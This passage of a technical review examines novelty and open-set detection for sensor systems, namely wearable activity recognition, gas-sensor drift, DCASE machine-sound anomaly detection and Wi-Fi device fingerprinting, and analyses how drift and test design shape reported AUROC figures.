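
Kim and Lee (2024), in *Self-supervised New Activity Detection in Sensor-based Smart Environments*, introduced CLAN, a method that trains only on known activities. It makes altered copies of each recording, for example by reversing it or shuffling its segments, and selects the alterations that are easiest to distinguish from the originals. A network then learns to separate the originals from these copies. The system does this separately for the signal over time and for its frequencies. A new recording counts as familiar if it and its altered copies closely match training examples and the network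 can correctly identify which alteration produced each copy.

Kim and Lee's main result is that CLAN improved AUROC by an average of 9.24% over the best competing method on each of five datasets. This gain is relative (a rise from 0.907 to 0.980 counts as 8%), and the average absolute gain is about 0.08. These tests used a single known activity, so CLAN did not have to tell known classes apart. When Kim and Lee made half the activities known, CLAN still came first on all five datasets, but its average AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.90, with a range of 0.78 to 0.99.

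These numbers are weak evidence of how well detection would work on a watch. Most of the datasets rely heavily on room sensors, such as motion and door sensors, and each sample is a whole episode of an activity instead of a window of a few seconds. The smallest dataset has only 120 episodes. Kim and Lee split the data at random, though they also tested CLAN on unseen people in a dataset of packing work, where AUROC fell by only about 2%.

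Some later researchers kept looking for better ways to reject unknown activities. In *Open-Set Sensor Human Activity Recognition Based on Reciprocal Time Series*, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2024) learned a pattern for each known activity that represents everything outside that activity. They reported better results than earlier methods on three public datasets.

Other papers try to name the unseen activity. *HALO* (2026) matches motion data to text descriptions. In its hardest setting, the model picks one of 87 candidate labels without information about which of them occur in the test. It was right 42.0% of the time, against 28.3% for the best competing method. *ActivityNarrated* (2026) withheld walking, sitting and jumping from training and then measured how often its model named them correctly for a new person. Picking a name from a list is a different task from rejecting an unknown activity,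 although *HALO* calls its setting "open-set", because an activity missing from all 87 labels would still get one of them.

### A tree of activities

Hi-OSCAR, McCarthy and colleagues' system, uses the fact that some activities are more alike than others. It arranges the known classes in a tree and labels each window through a series of two-way choices.

To build the tree, the developers briefly train a network on the known classes and average the features of each class. They merge the two classes whose averages are closest in direction, then repeat with the merged groups until only one remains. Eighteen known activities need 17 merges, so the tree has 18 end points and 17 internal nodes. Full training then pushes the network towards certainty at each node on the path to the correct activity and towards 50:50 at every other node. At those other nodes, the known data serve as a substitute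 for unknown activities. For example, a window of walking data trains the network to give bus and tram equal probability.

Suppose the first choice is between still and moving activities, the moving branch divides into cycling and going on foot, and going on foot divides into walking and running. A window of rowing gets 0.95 for moving, 0.55 for cycling and 0.5 for walking. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives its path likelihood:

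- cycling: 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52;
- walking: 0.95 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.21.

Running also gets 0.21, so the provisional label is cycling. The system then checks how doubtful the choices on that path were. The entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is 0 for a certain choice and 0.69 for an even one. The two choices that lead to cycling have entropies of 0.20 and 0.69, and their mean, 0.44, is the novelty score. A real cycling window with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97 would score 0.12.

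The system can also use the tree to roughly describe a rejected window. It follows the path down the tree and stops at the first choice whose entropy is unusually high compared with the training data. A rowing window, for example, would be described as "moving", which is more useful to a reviewer than "unknown" alone.

McCarthy and colleagues checked these descriptions by building a tree from all their activities and measuring how far the reported node lay from the withheld activity's proper place. The average distance was smallest when the system stopped at any choice whose entropy exceeded 85% of the training values. They found this setting using the withheld activities, so it may not be best for others. It would also stop about 15% of familiar windows at each choice, so it is suitable only for windows that the mean entropy has already flagged.

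### Nineteen activities, one missing

Few public datasets have enough variety for this kind of test, so McCarthy and colleagues recorded their own, called NFI_FARED. It contains about 40 hours of data on 19 activities, including cycling, riding escalators and dragging a 34-kilogram punching bag along a hallway. Fourteen people took part, but three of them replaced others who missed sessions, so the data is equivalent to eleven complete participants.

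| AUROC of Hi-OSCAR | Withheld activity |
|---|---|
| 0.86–0.90 | Dragging, cycling, standing |
| 0.73–0.79 | Throwing, sitting, train, escalator down, bus |
| 0.59–0.66 | Tram, stairs up, elevator down, car, kicking |
| 0.50–0.58 | Elevator up, escalator up, stairs down, walking, punching |
| 0.295 | Running |

The average is 0.66. The system recognised the remaining known classes about equally well whichever activity was withheld. Their macro-F1, an average over classes that penalises both missed and mistaken labels, stayed between 0.81 and 0.85. A developer who looked only at macro-F1 would not know that the system could detect dragging but not punching as an unseen activity.

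For comparison, McCarthy and colleagues used the same kind of feature network in three methods that have no tree. The first, OpenNet, trains the features of each known class to form a tight cluster, the second uses nearest neighbours, and the third is a type of autoencoder.

| Withheld class | Hi-OSCAR | OpenNet | Nearest neighbour | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragging | 0.898 | 0.631 | 0.693 | 0.471 |
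| Tram | 0.659 | 0.695 | 0.465 | 0.506 |
| Running | 0.295 | 0.731 | 0.614 | 0.545 |
| Unlabelled periods (OPPORTUNITY dataset) | 0.820 | 0.538 | 0.456 | 0.451 |

The first three rows were chosen to span Hi-OSCAR's range, from its best activity to its worst. Across all 19 activities and the unlabelled periods, Hi-OSCAR beat OpenNet in 13 of 20 cases. When several activities were missing together, it averaged 0.71 over seven combinations, against 0.64 for OpenNet. Hi-OSCAR also had a higher macro-F1 on the known classes in all of these tests, so it is the better choice overall, except for users who need to detect running as an unseen activity.

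It is less clear how much of this is due to the tree. In a test on tram, cycling and sitting, replacing the tree with an ordinary softmax layer lowered the average AUROC from 0.774 to 0.683. But the 50:50 training needs a tree, so the flat version lost both, and either change could explain the drop. Hi-OSCAR normally starts from weights that other researchers trained on 700,000 person-days of wearable data. When the feature network started from random weights instead, the tree gave no benefit (0.554 with it, 0.578 without).

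Trees built from measurements also did better than trees built from activity names. A tree built from the feature averages gave 0.774, one written by the language model Gemini 2.5 gave 0.708, and one from the dictionary database WordNet gave 0.616. This makes sense, since activities with similar names don't necessarily involve similar movements. But with only three withheld activities, the order could easily change.

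### Smart glasses

Cortese and colleagues, from the Politecnico di Milano and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, used three-second windows, each overlapping the last by half. In the laboratory, one group of volunteers sat and chewed, drank, nodded, shook their heads or simply breathed. Another group spoke, climbed stairs, cycled and walked on a treadmill. After the researchers excluded people with incomplete data, the seated group had 25 people and the active group only five. The public dataset, UCA-EHAR, has 20 people.

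The AUROC above 0.8 reported in the abstract is typical of the better scores but does not hold for every activity. In the study's own recordings, 41 of the 54 combinations of score and withheld activity reached 0.8. On UCA-EHAR, only 16 of 36 did.

Breathing was the hardest activity to detect in the first dataset, with AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.80 across the six scores. Cortese and colleagues suggest that sitting still acts as a baseline, because its small movements also occur during many other activities, and that a network trained without it has no reference for low motion. On UCA-EHAR, staying still was much easier to detect (0.79 to 0.90), perhaps because lying down remained among the known classes and could serve as the reference. Cortese and colleagues recommend including at least one low-motion activity in training. This advice is easy to follow, but it rests on one comparison between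 two datasets that also differ in people, sampling rate and activities.

An activity can be hard to recognise when it is known but easy to detect when it is unknown. As a known class, speaking had the lowest F1 of the nine activities, 0.47, partly because the network had only about a minute of speech from each of a few people. When speaking was withheld, kernel density estimation detected it with an AUROC of 0.91.

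The glasses did better on average than Hi-OSCAR, but this does not show that they or their scores are better detectors, because an unknown activity is harder to distinguish when there are more known activities it could resemble. With walking as the unknown activity, all six scores had an AUROC of at least 0.81 on the glasses study's own recordings, compared with 0.52 for Hi-OSCAR. The glasses' known activities included stairs but not running, whereas Hi-OSCAR's also included running, escalators and several other vigorous movements that could be confused with walking.

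### Why motion data are hard

Running illustrates the overlap between activities. It was the hardest activity to detect in both studies, even though one measured the forearm and lower back and the other the head. On UCA-EHAR, its AUROC was 0.37 with energy and 0.52 with the maximum logit. The best method for running in both studies was one that compares distances. The neighbour-distance ratio reached 0.72 on UCA-EHAR, and OpenNet reached 0.73 on NFI_FARED. The sensor data therefore contained a usable difference that the confidence-based scores did not capture. This may be because running resembles walking but is more vigorous, which could produce larger logits, though neither study tested this.

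McCarthy and colleagues found that when Hi-OSCAR made mistakes on running, it still placed the activity very near its proper position in the tree. They argue that such errors are acceptable in many applications. They might be acceptable for a step counter, but not for a forensic examiner who needs to know whether a suspect ran.

The effect of overlap on detection also depends on which of two similar activities is missing. When standing was a known class, Hi-OSCAR detected elevator rides poorly despite its air-pressure data, with an AUROC of 0.57 for rides up and 0.62 for rides down. When standing was the missing activity, AUROC was 0.865. Standing may be easier to detect because it resembles a ride up about as much as a ride down, so the choice between them stays near 50:50 and raises the entropy, while an elevator ride can be classified as standing with low entropy at every choice.

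Differences between people add to the problem. Hi-OSCAR's AUROC for kicking averaged 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.30 over the test runs, so the same method worked well for some groups of people and failed for others. Boyer and colleagues expect injured patients exercising at home to vary more than the healthy volunteers in their laboratory. New people also make detection difficult in other kinds of sensing. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) tests detectors on recordings of the brain's electrical activity from unseen patients. AUROC on its true unknowns was 0.64 for energy and 0.55 for softmax confidence, and the classifier correctly identified only 55% to 74% of known seizures.

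### What the null class hides

Many activity datasets have a "null" class for unlabelled periods, which often contain known activities. In *HARMES* (2026), a dataset with motion, sound and environmental sensors, participants spent most of the time between scripted activities standing around and walking to the next one.

The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate. If a share q of the null windows really show known activities, and these score like other known windows, a detector with a true AUROC of A will appear to have

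(1 − q)A + q/2.

With A = 0.90 and q = 0.4, the measured value is 0.74, and the drop from 0.90 would be entirely due to the labels. Boyer and colleagues left out the null class of one dataset for this reason. *HARMES* has a better remedy. Each participant also recorded an hour of background activities chosen not to overlap with the target classes, and the researchers labelled every target activity that occurred anyway.

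What belongs in the null class can be a matter of judgement. Cherian, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of the NULL Class on In-the-Wild Human Activity Recognition*, had nine people wear smartwatches during their normal routines and label seven activities with a phone app. The researchers moved one participant's recordings with an electric toothbrush from "brushing teeth" to null because the hand movements are different, but a health app would presumably need to count them as brushing.

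That study also shows how common unknown events can be, since only 5.5% of its 107 hours of data showed one of the seven target activities. Suppose a detector flags 64% of unknown events while wrongly flagging 5% of target activity, as in the earlier bell-curve example with an AUROC of 0.92. In 100 hours of such data, it would accept about 5 hours of target activity and 34 hours of unknown events, so only 13% of the accepted time would be target activity. Boyer and colleagues instead trimmed their everyday recordings to the same length as the exercises, so their results don't show how many wrong labels a user would see.

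### New activities, familiar conditions

Prijatelj and colleagues list new activities, objects, environments and sensor changes among the kinds of novelty a recognition system can meet. Leave-one-activity-out testing introduces new activities and, if done properly, new people, but the objects, environments and sensors stay much as they were in training. In the glasses study, for example, volunteers performed set tasks in one laboratory. NFI_FARED is more varied because participants attached the sensors themselves, received few instructions and recorded real journeys home, but each person's sessions were only days apart.

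The resulting AUROCs are therefore best read as estimates of how well a system detects unfamiliar activities under familiar conditions. They are probably higher than a device would achieve in long-term use, because its known activities will also start to look unfamiliar. These studies don't provide enough information to work out how much AUROC would fall. Measuring that requires recording the same people again after a long gap. This is feasible, since four of the nine participants in the study by Cherian and colleagues were recorded again more than a year after the first round.

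## What happens to AUROC when the known data drift?

Temporal drift can lower AUROC, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the scores of known inputs move relative to those of unknown ones. A single AUROC computed over many months of data can hide any of these outcomes. In tests on gas sensors, machine sounds and Wi-Fi devices, many detectors did much worse under changed conditions, though none of these tests isolates the effect of time.

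### When only the known scores move

In the earlier bell-curve example, the scores of known inputs follow N(0,1), those of unknown inputs follow N(2,1), and AUROC is 0.92. More generally, if known scores have mean m_K and standard deviation s_K, and unknown scores have mean m_U and standard deviation s_U, then

AUROC = Φ((m_U − m_K) / √(s_U² + s_K²)).

Suppose a watch strap loosens over several months, and every familiar activity scores 1 higher while the scores of unknown activities stay the same. The difference between the means falls from 2 to 1, and AUROC falls to Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. If the operator raises the threshold to bring the false-alarm rate back to 5%, the watch detects 26% of unknown events, compared with 64% before the drift. A different threshold can't recover the loss, because the two sets of scores now overlap more.

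A test that mixes old and new data makes this fall look smaller. If half of the known test windows are fresh and half have drifted, half of the unknown-known pairs have an AUROC of 0.92 and the other half 0.76. The pooled AUROC is their average, 0.84, which is wrong for both periods. With nine fresh windows for every drifted one, it would be 0.91, and the drift would be hard to notice. The pooled value depends on how much data the researchers collected in each period.

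Unknown events can drift too. If the loose strap also raises their scores by 1, there are four ways to combine the periods:

| | Unknown events before drift (mean 2) | Unknown events after drift (mean 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Known inputs before drift (mean 0)** | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| **Known inputs after drift (mean 1)** | 0.76 | 0.92 |

When the known and unknown scores rise by the same amount, AUROC within each period stays at 0.92. Comparing old known data with new unknown data gives 0.98, but the increase comes entirely from the drift. Pooling the two periods in equal parts gives 0.90, which looks like a small decline even though AUROC is the same in both periods.

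Researchers should therefore report AUROC separately for each period and state when they recorded the training data, the known test data and the unknown test data. Otherwise, "AUROC in month 12" could compare unknown events from month 12 with known recordings from month 1.

Drift can also make known scores more variable without changing their average. If the standard deviation of known scores in the example doubles to 2, AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.81. *Sub-Band Spectral Matching with Localized Score Aggregation for Robust Anomalous Sound Detection* (Saengthong and Shinozaki, 2026) explains how background noise can increase this variability in detectors that compare a machine's sound with stored recordings of normal operation.

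Such a detector usually summarizes a sound clip as one list of numbers and finds the most similar stored clip. Suppose the low frequencies of a new, healthy clip match stored clip A perfectly, while the high frequencies match stored clip B. The detector can use only one of these matches, so part of the healthy clip looks unusual. The usual similarity measure also gives loud frequency bands more weight than quiet ones, so a change in background noise can shift which bands dominate the score.

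Saengthong and Shinozaki instead match each frequency band separately and average the results with equal weight. This helps the healthy clip in the example, but it could also make a fault look normal if each band sounds familiar and only the combination is new. Their mathematical condition for an improvement reflects this risk by requiring the reduction in spread to outweigh any loss of separation between normal and faulty sounds.

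### What each test design can establish

How researchers split data from several periods into training and test sets can greatly change the result. Suppose a gas sensor's reading for a known odour rises by 1 unit per batch of measurements, from 1 in batch 1 to 10 in batch 10. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest training reading, and for simplicity an unknown odour always scores 3.

| Test design | Training data | Score of the known odour | AUROC |
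|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Some readings from every batch | 0 | 1 |
| Held-out batch | The nine other batches | 1 | 1 |
| Past to future | Batches 1 to 5 | 1 in batch 6, rising to 5 in batch 10 | 1 in batches 6 and 7, 0.5 in batch 8, 0 in batches 9 and 10 |

A random split shows whether a sensor can distinguish the odours but, as noted earlier, hides slow drift.

Splitting a file into consecutive blocks is stricter only if the file is in time order. Siwek and colleagues split their root pathogen data this way but could not confirm that the file followed the order of measurement, and they found no sign of day-to-day differences between blocks. Either the file was out of order or earlier processing had removed the differences, so the blocks don't test drift in either case.

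Holding out a whole batch tests whether a system works on a recording session that was not in its training data. This is an easy test for slow drift, because the training data usually include sessions from before and after the missing one, so the system only has to interpolate. In the example, the known odour moves nine units over the full record but is never more than one batch away from its nearest training reading. The test is more realistic for changes that come and go, such as humid days, since later sessions may resemble earlier ones.

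Training on earlier data and testing on later data comes closest to deployment. If developers train once and test every later batch, they get AUROC as a function of the system's age. If they retrain before each test on all the data collected so far, they estimate the performance of a maintained system. The training set then grows as the sensor ages, so the benefit of more data can hide the effect of ageing. Using the same number of training readings each time avoids this.

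Even a past-to-future test doesn't show how much of a poor result is due to drift, because the later batches might have been difficult anyway. To separate the two, researchers can train two versions of the system on equal amounts of data, one from earlier batches and one from part of the test batch, and test both on the rest of that batch. The difference in AUROC estimates how much training on old data lowers the score.

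Each of these designs may also follow only one device. Ten batches from one sensor array show how that array aged, but another could age differently.

### Three years of gas readings

Siwek and colleagues tested their methods on the public Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset, which other researchers recorded. It contains 13,910 measurements of six gases, made with sixteen metal-oxide sensors over 36 months and divided into ten chronological batches. Siwek and colleagues held out whole batches in their tests.

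They tested on each of the ten batches in turn, training on the other nine and leaving one gas out of training as the unknown. Ten batches and six gases give 60 combinations, but batches 3, 4 and 5 contain no toluene, so 57 remain. Known and unknown test readings always came from the same batch, which avoids misleadingly comparing old known data with new unknown data.

Closed-set accuracy was between 85% and 89%. AUROC averaged 0.628 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.680 for softmax confidence, 0.715 for a support vector machine and 0.739 for a random forest. The best result, 0.768, came from averaging the class probabilities of the network and the support vector machine. Softmax confidence did better than on the root pathogens, where it averaged 0.567 and was the worst of the five methods. The other four did much worse than on the pathogens, including Mahalanobis distance, which had been the best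 there.

The reversal is weak evidence about which score to prefer. As with the pathogens, Siwek and colleagues count only the six withheld gases as independent. The averaged classifiers beat Mahalanobis distance for five of the six gases, but the two methods' 95% intervals overlap (0.586 to 0.879 and 0.520 to 0.746). None of the four differences the researchers tested was statistically significant (corrected p = 0.88 for each).

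As in the pathogen study, no comparison could have reached significance. With six pairs, the rank test can't give a p-value below 0.031, and correcting for four comparisons raises that minimum to 0.125. The non-significant results therefore don't show that the methods perform equally well.

It is also uncertain how much of the reversal is due to drift, because the two experiments used different odours, sensor measurements and networks. The support vector machine also differed, separating classes with flat boundaries on the gas data and curved ones on the root pathogens. The study does not report results for a random split of the gas data, which would show how each score performs on the same gases when training and test readings come from the same periods.

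Siwek and colleagues suspect that Mahalanobis distance performed poorly because the class centres had moved, but there is another possible explanation. The nine training batches already include much of the drift, which may spread the examples of each gas widely. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions with a wide spread, so an unknown gas that differs from the known ones in the same direction as the drift would look familiar, even if the class centres were updated. In the earlier walking example, a window at (0, 2) scored 16 because the variance in the second feature was only 0.25. If drift in the training data raised that variance to 4, the same window would score 1.

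The choice of unknown gas affected the results more than the choice of batch. For the averaged classifiers, the mean result ranged from 0.639 to 0.886 across batches and from 0.358 to 0.900 across gases. The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they are consistent with the AUROCs it reports. On at least one gas, then, the best method in the comparison performed worse than chance. An AUROC for each period is still hard to interpret without knowing which class was unknown.

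These figures are not forecasts of how an electronic nose would perform in deployment, because the training data included batches collected after the test batch in every case except when the tenth batch was held out. An electronic nose that has to work for years with its original training data would face larger changes than those in most of these tests, so its AUROC could well be lower.

### Machine sounds under two conditions

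Task 2 of the DCASE challenge (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events), the machine-fault competition mentioned earlier, reports AUROC separately for familiar and changed conditions. The task is anomaly detection rather than open-set recognition, but drift affects the scores in the same way.

For each machine, entrants get 990 normal clips from a source condition and ten from a target condition, which may differ in speed, load or background noise. The test for each of the seven development machines has 100 normal and 100 anomalous clips in total, drawn from both conditions. The system must use one threshold for both conditions, without information about which one a test clip comes from, according to the 2026 rules by Nishida and colleagues.

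The organisers calculate two AUROCs per machine. One compares normal clips from the source condition with all the anomalous clips, and the other compares normal clips from the target condition with the same anomalous clips. Because the anomalous clips come from both conditions, these values differ from an AUROC calculated within one condition.

Suppose the target condition raises every score by 1, for healthy and faulty machines alike, as in the table of four combinations above. AUROC within each condition is 0.92. If half of the anomalies come from each condition, the DCASE method gives a source AUROC of 0.95, the average of the table's top row, and a target AUROC of 0.84, the average of the bottom row. The offset lowers the target AUROC even though it doesn't change AUROC within either condition, which is sensible for a system that needs one threshold to work in both.

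The official score is the harmonic mean of these AUROCs and a partial AUROC for each machine, which covers false-alarm rates up to 10%. A harmonic mean is sensitive to low values, so a system can't make up for failing in the target condition by excelling in the source one. For example, AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.45, whereas their ordinary average is 0.6. Under the formula in the rules, a system at chance would have a partial AUROC of 0.05, but the published values are mostly between 0.5 and 0.6, even for systems near chance. The organisers have presumably rescaled them so that chance is 0.5.

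The 2026 baseline is an autoencoder with two ways of scoring a clip. One uses plain reconstruction error. The other measures the error with two Mahalanobis distances, one fitted to each condition, and takes the smaller. Nishida and colleagues give these AUROCs for the development machines, averaged over five runs:

| Machine | Reconstruction error: source | Reconstruction error: target | Mahalanobis: source | Mahalanobis: target |
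|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Toy car, simulated recording | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Fan | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Gearbox | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Slide rail | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Bearing | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Valve | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With reconstruction error as the anomaly score, average AUROC falls from 0.67 in the source condition to 0.53 in the target condition. The toy car is the worst case, with a healthy car in the target condition receiving a higher anomaly score than a faulty one in 62% of comparisons. AUROC does not fall for the valve, so a change in conditions does not always reduce it.

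The two-distance version raises the toy car's AUROC in the target condition from 0.38 to 0.53, which suggests that even ten examples of a new condition can help. But the average gain in the target condition is only 0.02, and the valve's AUROC falls in both conditions.

Most of this difference is not visible in the public DCASE ranking, which lists a single AUROC per machine. For the baselines, that figure is the average of source and target. The toy car with reconstruction error is listed at 0.57, although the detector is fairly good in one condition and worse than chance in the other. A reader who sees only the average would think it was slightly useful in both.

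### Does better performance under drift cost performance without it?

Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2025), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*, found a negative correlation between source and target AUROC among the 20 leading teams, which seems to suggest a trade-off between the two. The top three teams had official scores within one percentage point of each other but balanced the source and target conditions differently.

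Differences in how systems adjust their scores could produce this pattern. In the bell-curve example, a system that leaves the offset of 1 in place gets an AUROC of 0.95 on the source and 0.84 on the target. One that removes the offset gets 0.92 on both, and one that subtracts twice the offset gets 0.84 on the source and 0.95 on the target. All three detect equally well within each condition, but the systems with higher source AUROC have lower target AUROC. The system that removes the offset also has the highest harmonic mean, 0.92 compared with 0.89 for the other two.

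The negative correlation could also result from looking only at the top 20 teams, even if none exists among all the entrants. The official score depends on both AUROCs, so a team with a low source AUROC can reach the top 20 only if its target AUROC is high.

Of the 35 teams in the competition, six beat the baselines in the source condition, 25 in the target condition and four in both. If success in the two conditions were independent, we would expect about 4.3 teams (6 × 25/35) to beat the baselines in both. Nishida and colleagues take the small number as a sign of how hard it is to improve both at once, but the difficulty of beating the source baseline at all could explain it equally well. With so few teams, a modest trade-off between the conditions remains possible, but the evidence for one is weak.

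The 2025 results also cast doubt on tuning a system with data from other machines. Among the top 20 teams, a high AUROC on the development machines did not indicate a high AUROC on the new machines in the final test. Entrants had no recordings of faults in the new machines to guide their choices, and factories usually don't either.

### The 2026 results

The 2026 competition provided two microphones, one close to the machine and one farther away, so that entrants could separate the machine's sound from background noise. MERL (2026), Mitsubishi Electric's research organisation, reports that its team came first out of 51. DCASE lists the team's official score as 70.2%, ahead of 65.5% for the next team, 59.8% for the reconstruction baseline and 54.8% for the Mahalanobis baseline. Just over half of the teams beat the better baseline.

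The winning method addresses one cause of drift, changing background noise. Fujimura, Wichern and colleagues (2026), in *The MERL Systems for DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 4* (the title has the wrong task number), trained networks on simulated noisy recordings to recover the features of the clean sound, using the second microphone to capture noise. They then looked for anomalies in the cleaned features. Healthy machines should keep their low scores when the noise in a factory changes, as long as the cleaned features stay the same.

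The winning system's AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.72 on four of the five test machines and 0.89 on the fifth, a blower with a dust collector. On the development machines it ranged from 0.58 for the fan to 0.98 for the valve. These figures are averages for whole machines, so they don't isolate the drop in AUROC in the target condition.

A good AUROC did not guarantee a usable alarm either. Entrants also submitted normal-or-anomalous decisions, which did not count towards the ranking. Four teams' best-ranked entries labelled every clip from all five machines as anomalous, even though one of these systems had an AUROC of 0.87 on the blower.

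DCASE tests the effect of changed conditions, such as a new machine speed, rather than the effect of time, such as a year of wear. Its division into source and target does not put the recordings in order of age. The sounds also come from a laboratory, where the organisers played factory and suburban noise through loudspeakers. For five of the seven development machines, they simulated the recordings by combining existing sounds with measurements of how sound travels from the machine and the loudspeakers to the microphones. The results are good evidence that a change in operation or noise can ruin a detector's ranking, but they give no basis for predicting how soon that will happen in a real factory.

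### Wi-Fi devices at nine locations

The Wi-Fi fingerprinting study by Zhang and colleagues covers a longer period and does require the system to tell known classes apart. The researchers recorded signals at nine locations over about a year, indoors and outdoors, in moving and stationary surroundings, and with and without a clear line of sight. They developed their system with data from locations 1 and 2, then tested it at all nine with the same 15 known and four unknown devices.

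The table gives open-set accuracy, the share of signals for which the system either named the right known device or rejected an unknown one. C²T-OpenMax is the paper's improved version of OpenMax. The reciprocal-points method learns to represent what lies outside each known class.

| Method | Locations 1 and 2 | Location 4 | Location 5 | Location 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 85.8% | 79.2% | 70.0% | 70.4% |
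| OpenMax | 85.9% | 79.6% | 69.2% | 69.6% |
| Class-specific reconstruction | 86.1% | 86.4% | 78.9% | 70.3% |
| Reciprocal points | 88.0% | 84.3% | 89.8% | 66.4% |
| C²T-OpenMax | 95.7% | 80.5% | 90.3% | 84.6% |

Ordinary OpenMax loses almost 17 percentage points between the development locations and location 5, while C²T-OpenMax loses about five, so the advantage of C²T-OpenMax is larger at location 5 than at the development locations. But at location 4, where reflected signals are especially strong, C²T-OpenMax is less than one point better than OpenMax and clearly worse than two other methods. The reciprocal-points method is second best at location 5 but the worst of the five at location 9, so a test at any single new location could have led to a different recommendation.

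Open-set accuracy falls if the system confuses two known devices, accepts an unknown one or rejects a known one. Zhang and colleagues kept the rejection threshold fixed across locations. They also plotted AUROC for each location and found the same overall trends, so their method's gains do not come from the threshold alone.

The AUROCs reported as numbers, including 0.902 for OpenMax and 0.991 for C²T-OpenMax, pool the test data from all locations. The higher a pooled AUROC is, the less room it leaves for a poor result at any one location. If each of the nine locations supplied the same number of known signals, an average of 0.991 means that the known signals from the worst location have an AUROC of at least 0.91 against the pooled unknown signals, even if every other location had a perfect 1. With an average of 0.902, the worst location's AUROC could be as low as 0.12. The pooled result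 is therefore reassuring for C²T-OpenMax but much less informative for OpenMax.

That reassurance applies only to the devices in the pooled test, which had 12 known and seven unknown devices, whereas the other test had 15 and four. C²T-OpenMax reached an open-set accuracy of 95.9% in the pooled test and averaged 89.3% across the location groups in the other test. The pooled set of devices may have been easier to identify.

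Zhang and colleagues report results by location, not by date, so their results don't separate device ageing from differences between places. The drop at location 5 could come from its walls, from months of change in the transmitters, or from both. Retesting the same devices with the same receiver at locations 1 and 2 at the end of the year would have largely separated the two effects, because a new place could not explain a fall in AUROC there.

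## Can a system tell a new event from a familiar one that has drifted?

A single novelty score can't tell a new event from a familiar one that has drifted. A new activity, such as rowing with the watch on the usual wrist, may look just as unfamiliar as a known one, such as walking with the watch on the other wrist. To separate the two, a system needs additional information, such as a recording of an empty room, a second sensor or an answer from the wearer, and each of these works only under certain assumptions.

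### Opposite labels for the same input

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag drifted inputs from known classes, so one study may count such a flag as an error and another as a success.

In the earlier bell-curve example, novelty scores follow N(0,1) for known activities and N(2,1) for unknown ones. Here, a loose strap raises the mean score of known activities and leaves the scores of unknown ones unchanged.

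| Mean score of drifted known windows | AUROC, unknown against drifted known | AUROC, drifted known against undrifted known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

A score that hardly changes when a sensor's strap loosens is good for detecting a new activity such as rowing, but not for detecting the loose strap. The AUROC of 0.897 for detecting changed Wi-Fi conditions therefore can't be compared with the 0.87 that Cortese and colleagues reported for detecting unseen activities on smart glasses.

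Even within one benchmark, images in a changed style can be positives in one task and negatives in another. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a collection of face images in several visual styles, uses AUROC for a task in which such images are the positives. It also uses AUROC for a task in which they are the only negatives and new classes are the positives.

*OODBench* (2026) describes a recent shift towards failure detection, in which the system should flag any input that it would mislabel. The watch should then flag drifted walking only if it would mislabel the activity, for example as cycling. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) instead treats new categories and changed conditions as independent axes, and argues for flagging each separately.

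### Wi-HAR: eleven changes of conditions

Cotti and colleagues designed Wi-HAR, a Wi-Fi system, to warn when conditions change. In a laboratory, one person performed twelve activities, including leaving the room empty, for 80 seconds each. A router on one wall transmitted the signal, and a router with four antennas on the opposite wall received it.

For each antenna, a three-second window contains 450 measurements in each of 256 frequency bands. A variational autoencoder compresses these 115,200 numbers into two bell curves, each described by a mean and a variance. A small classifier then uses the 16 numbers from all four antennas to label the activity. Its median accuracy was 96.6%, compared with 70.8% to 81.5% for networks that used a single antenna.

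Cotti and colleagues compared three final layers: an ordinary softmax layer, the evidential layer described earlier, and a generative evidential layer, which adds an adversarial network during training. For the softmax layer, they measured uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probabilities. A window gets a high anomaly score when its uncertainty ranks near the top or bottom among training windows with the same predicted activity.

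The test compared eleven further datasets of 480 windows each against 480 held-out windows from the original set-up. Training used only receiver a. The table gives AUROC for receivers a, b and c in that order, except in the first row, which has only b and c.

| What changed | Evidential | Generative evidential | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver position only | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.92, 0.33 |
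| Different person | 0.69, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.57, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.51, 0.65, 0.54 |
| Same person, a few hours later | 0.79, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.88, 0.76 | 0.70, 0.93, 0.74 |
| Office instead of laboratory, on another day | 0.91, 0.67, 0.97 | 0.89, 0.80, 0.54 | 0.66, 0.61, 0.70 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.897 | 0.821 | 0.662 |

With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the evidential layer detected 82.5% of the changed windows and flagged 5.2% of the held-out ones. The generative version detected 65.1% and flagged 3.9%, and softmax detected 22.5% and flagged 5.6%.

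The average evidential AUROC is probably too high an estimate for a system that stays in one place. All the datasets from receivers b and c involve a change of receiver as well as any change of person, session or room. Moving the receiver alone gives 0.97 or more, so the 0.97 for a different person at receivers b and c may be due entirely to the change of receiver. At receiver a, the evidential AUROC was 0.69 for a new person, 0.79 after a few hours and 0.91 in the office, an average of 0.80.

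There is also no control recording in which nothing changed. The held-out windows came from the same 80-second recordings as the training windows, so a window from any other recording might look unusual. The closest control is the later session at receiver a, with the same person in the same laboratory, where AUROC was still 0.79. In an open-set system, those detections would be false alarms within hours of installation.

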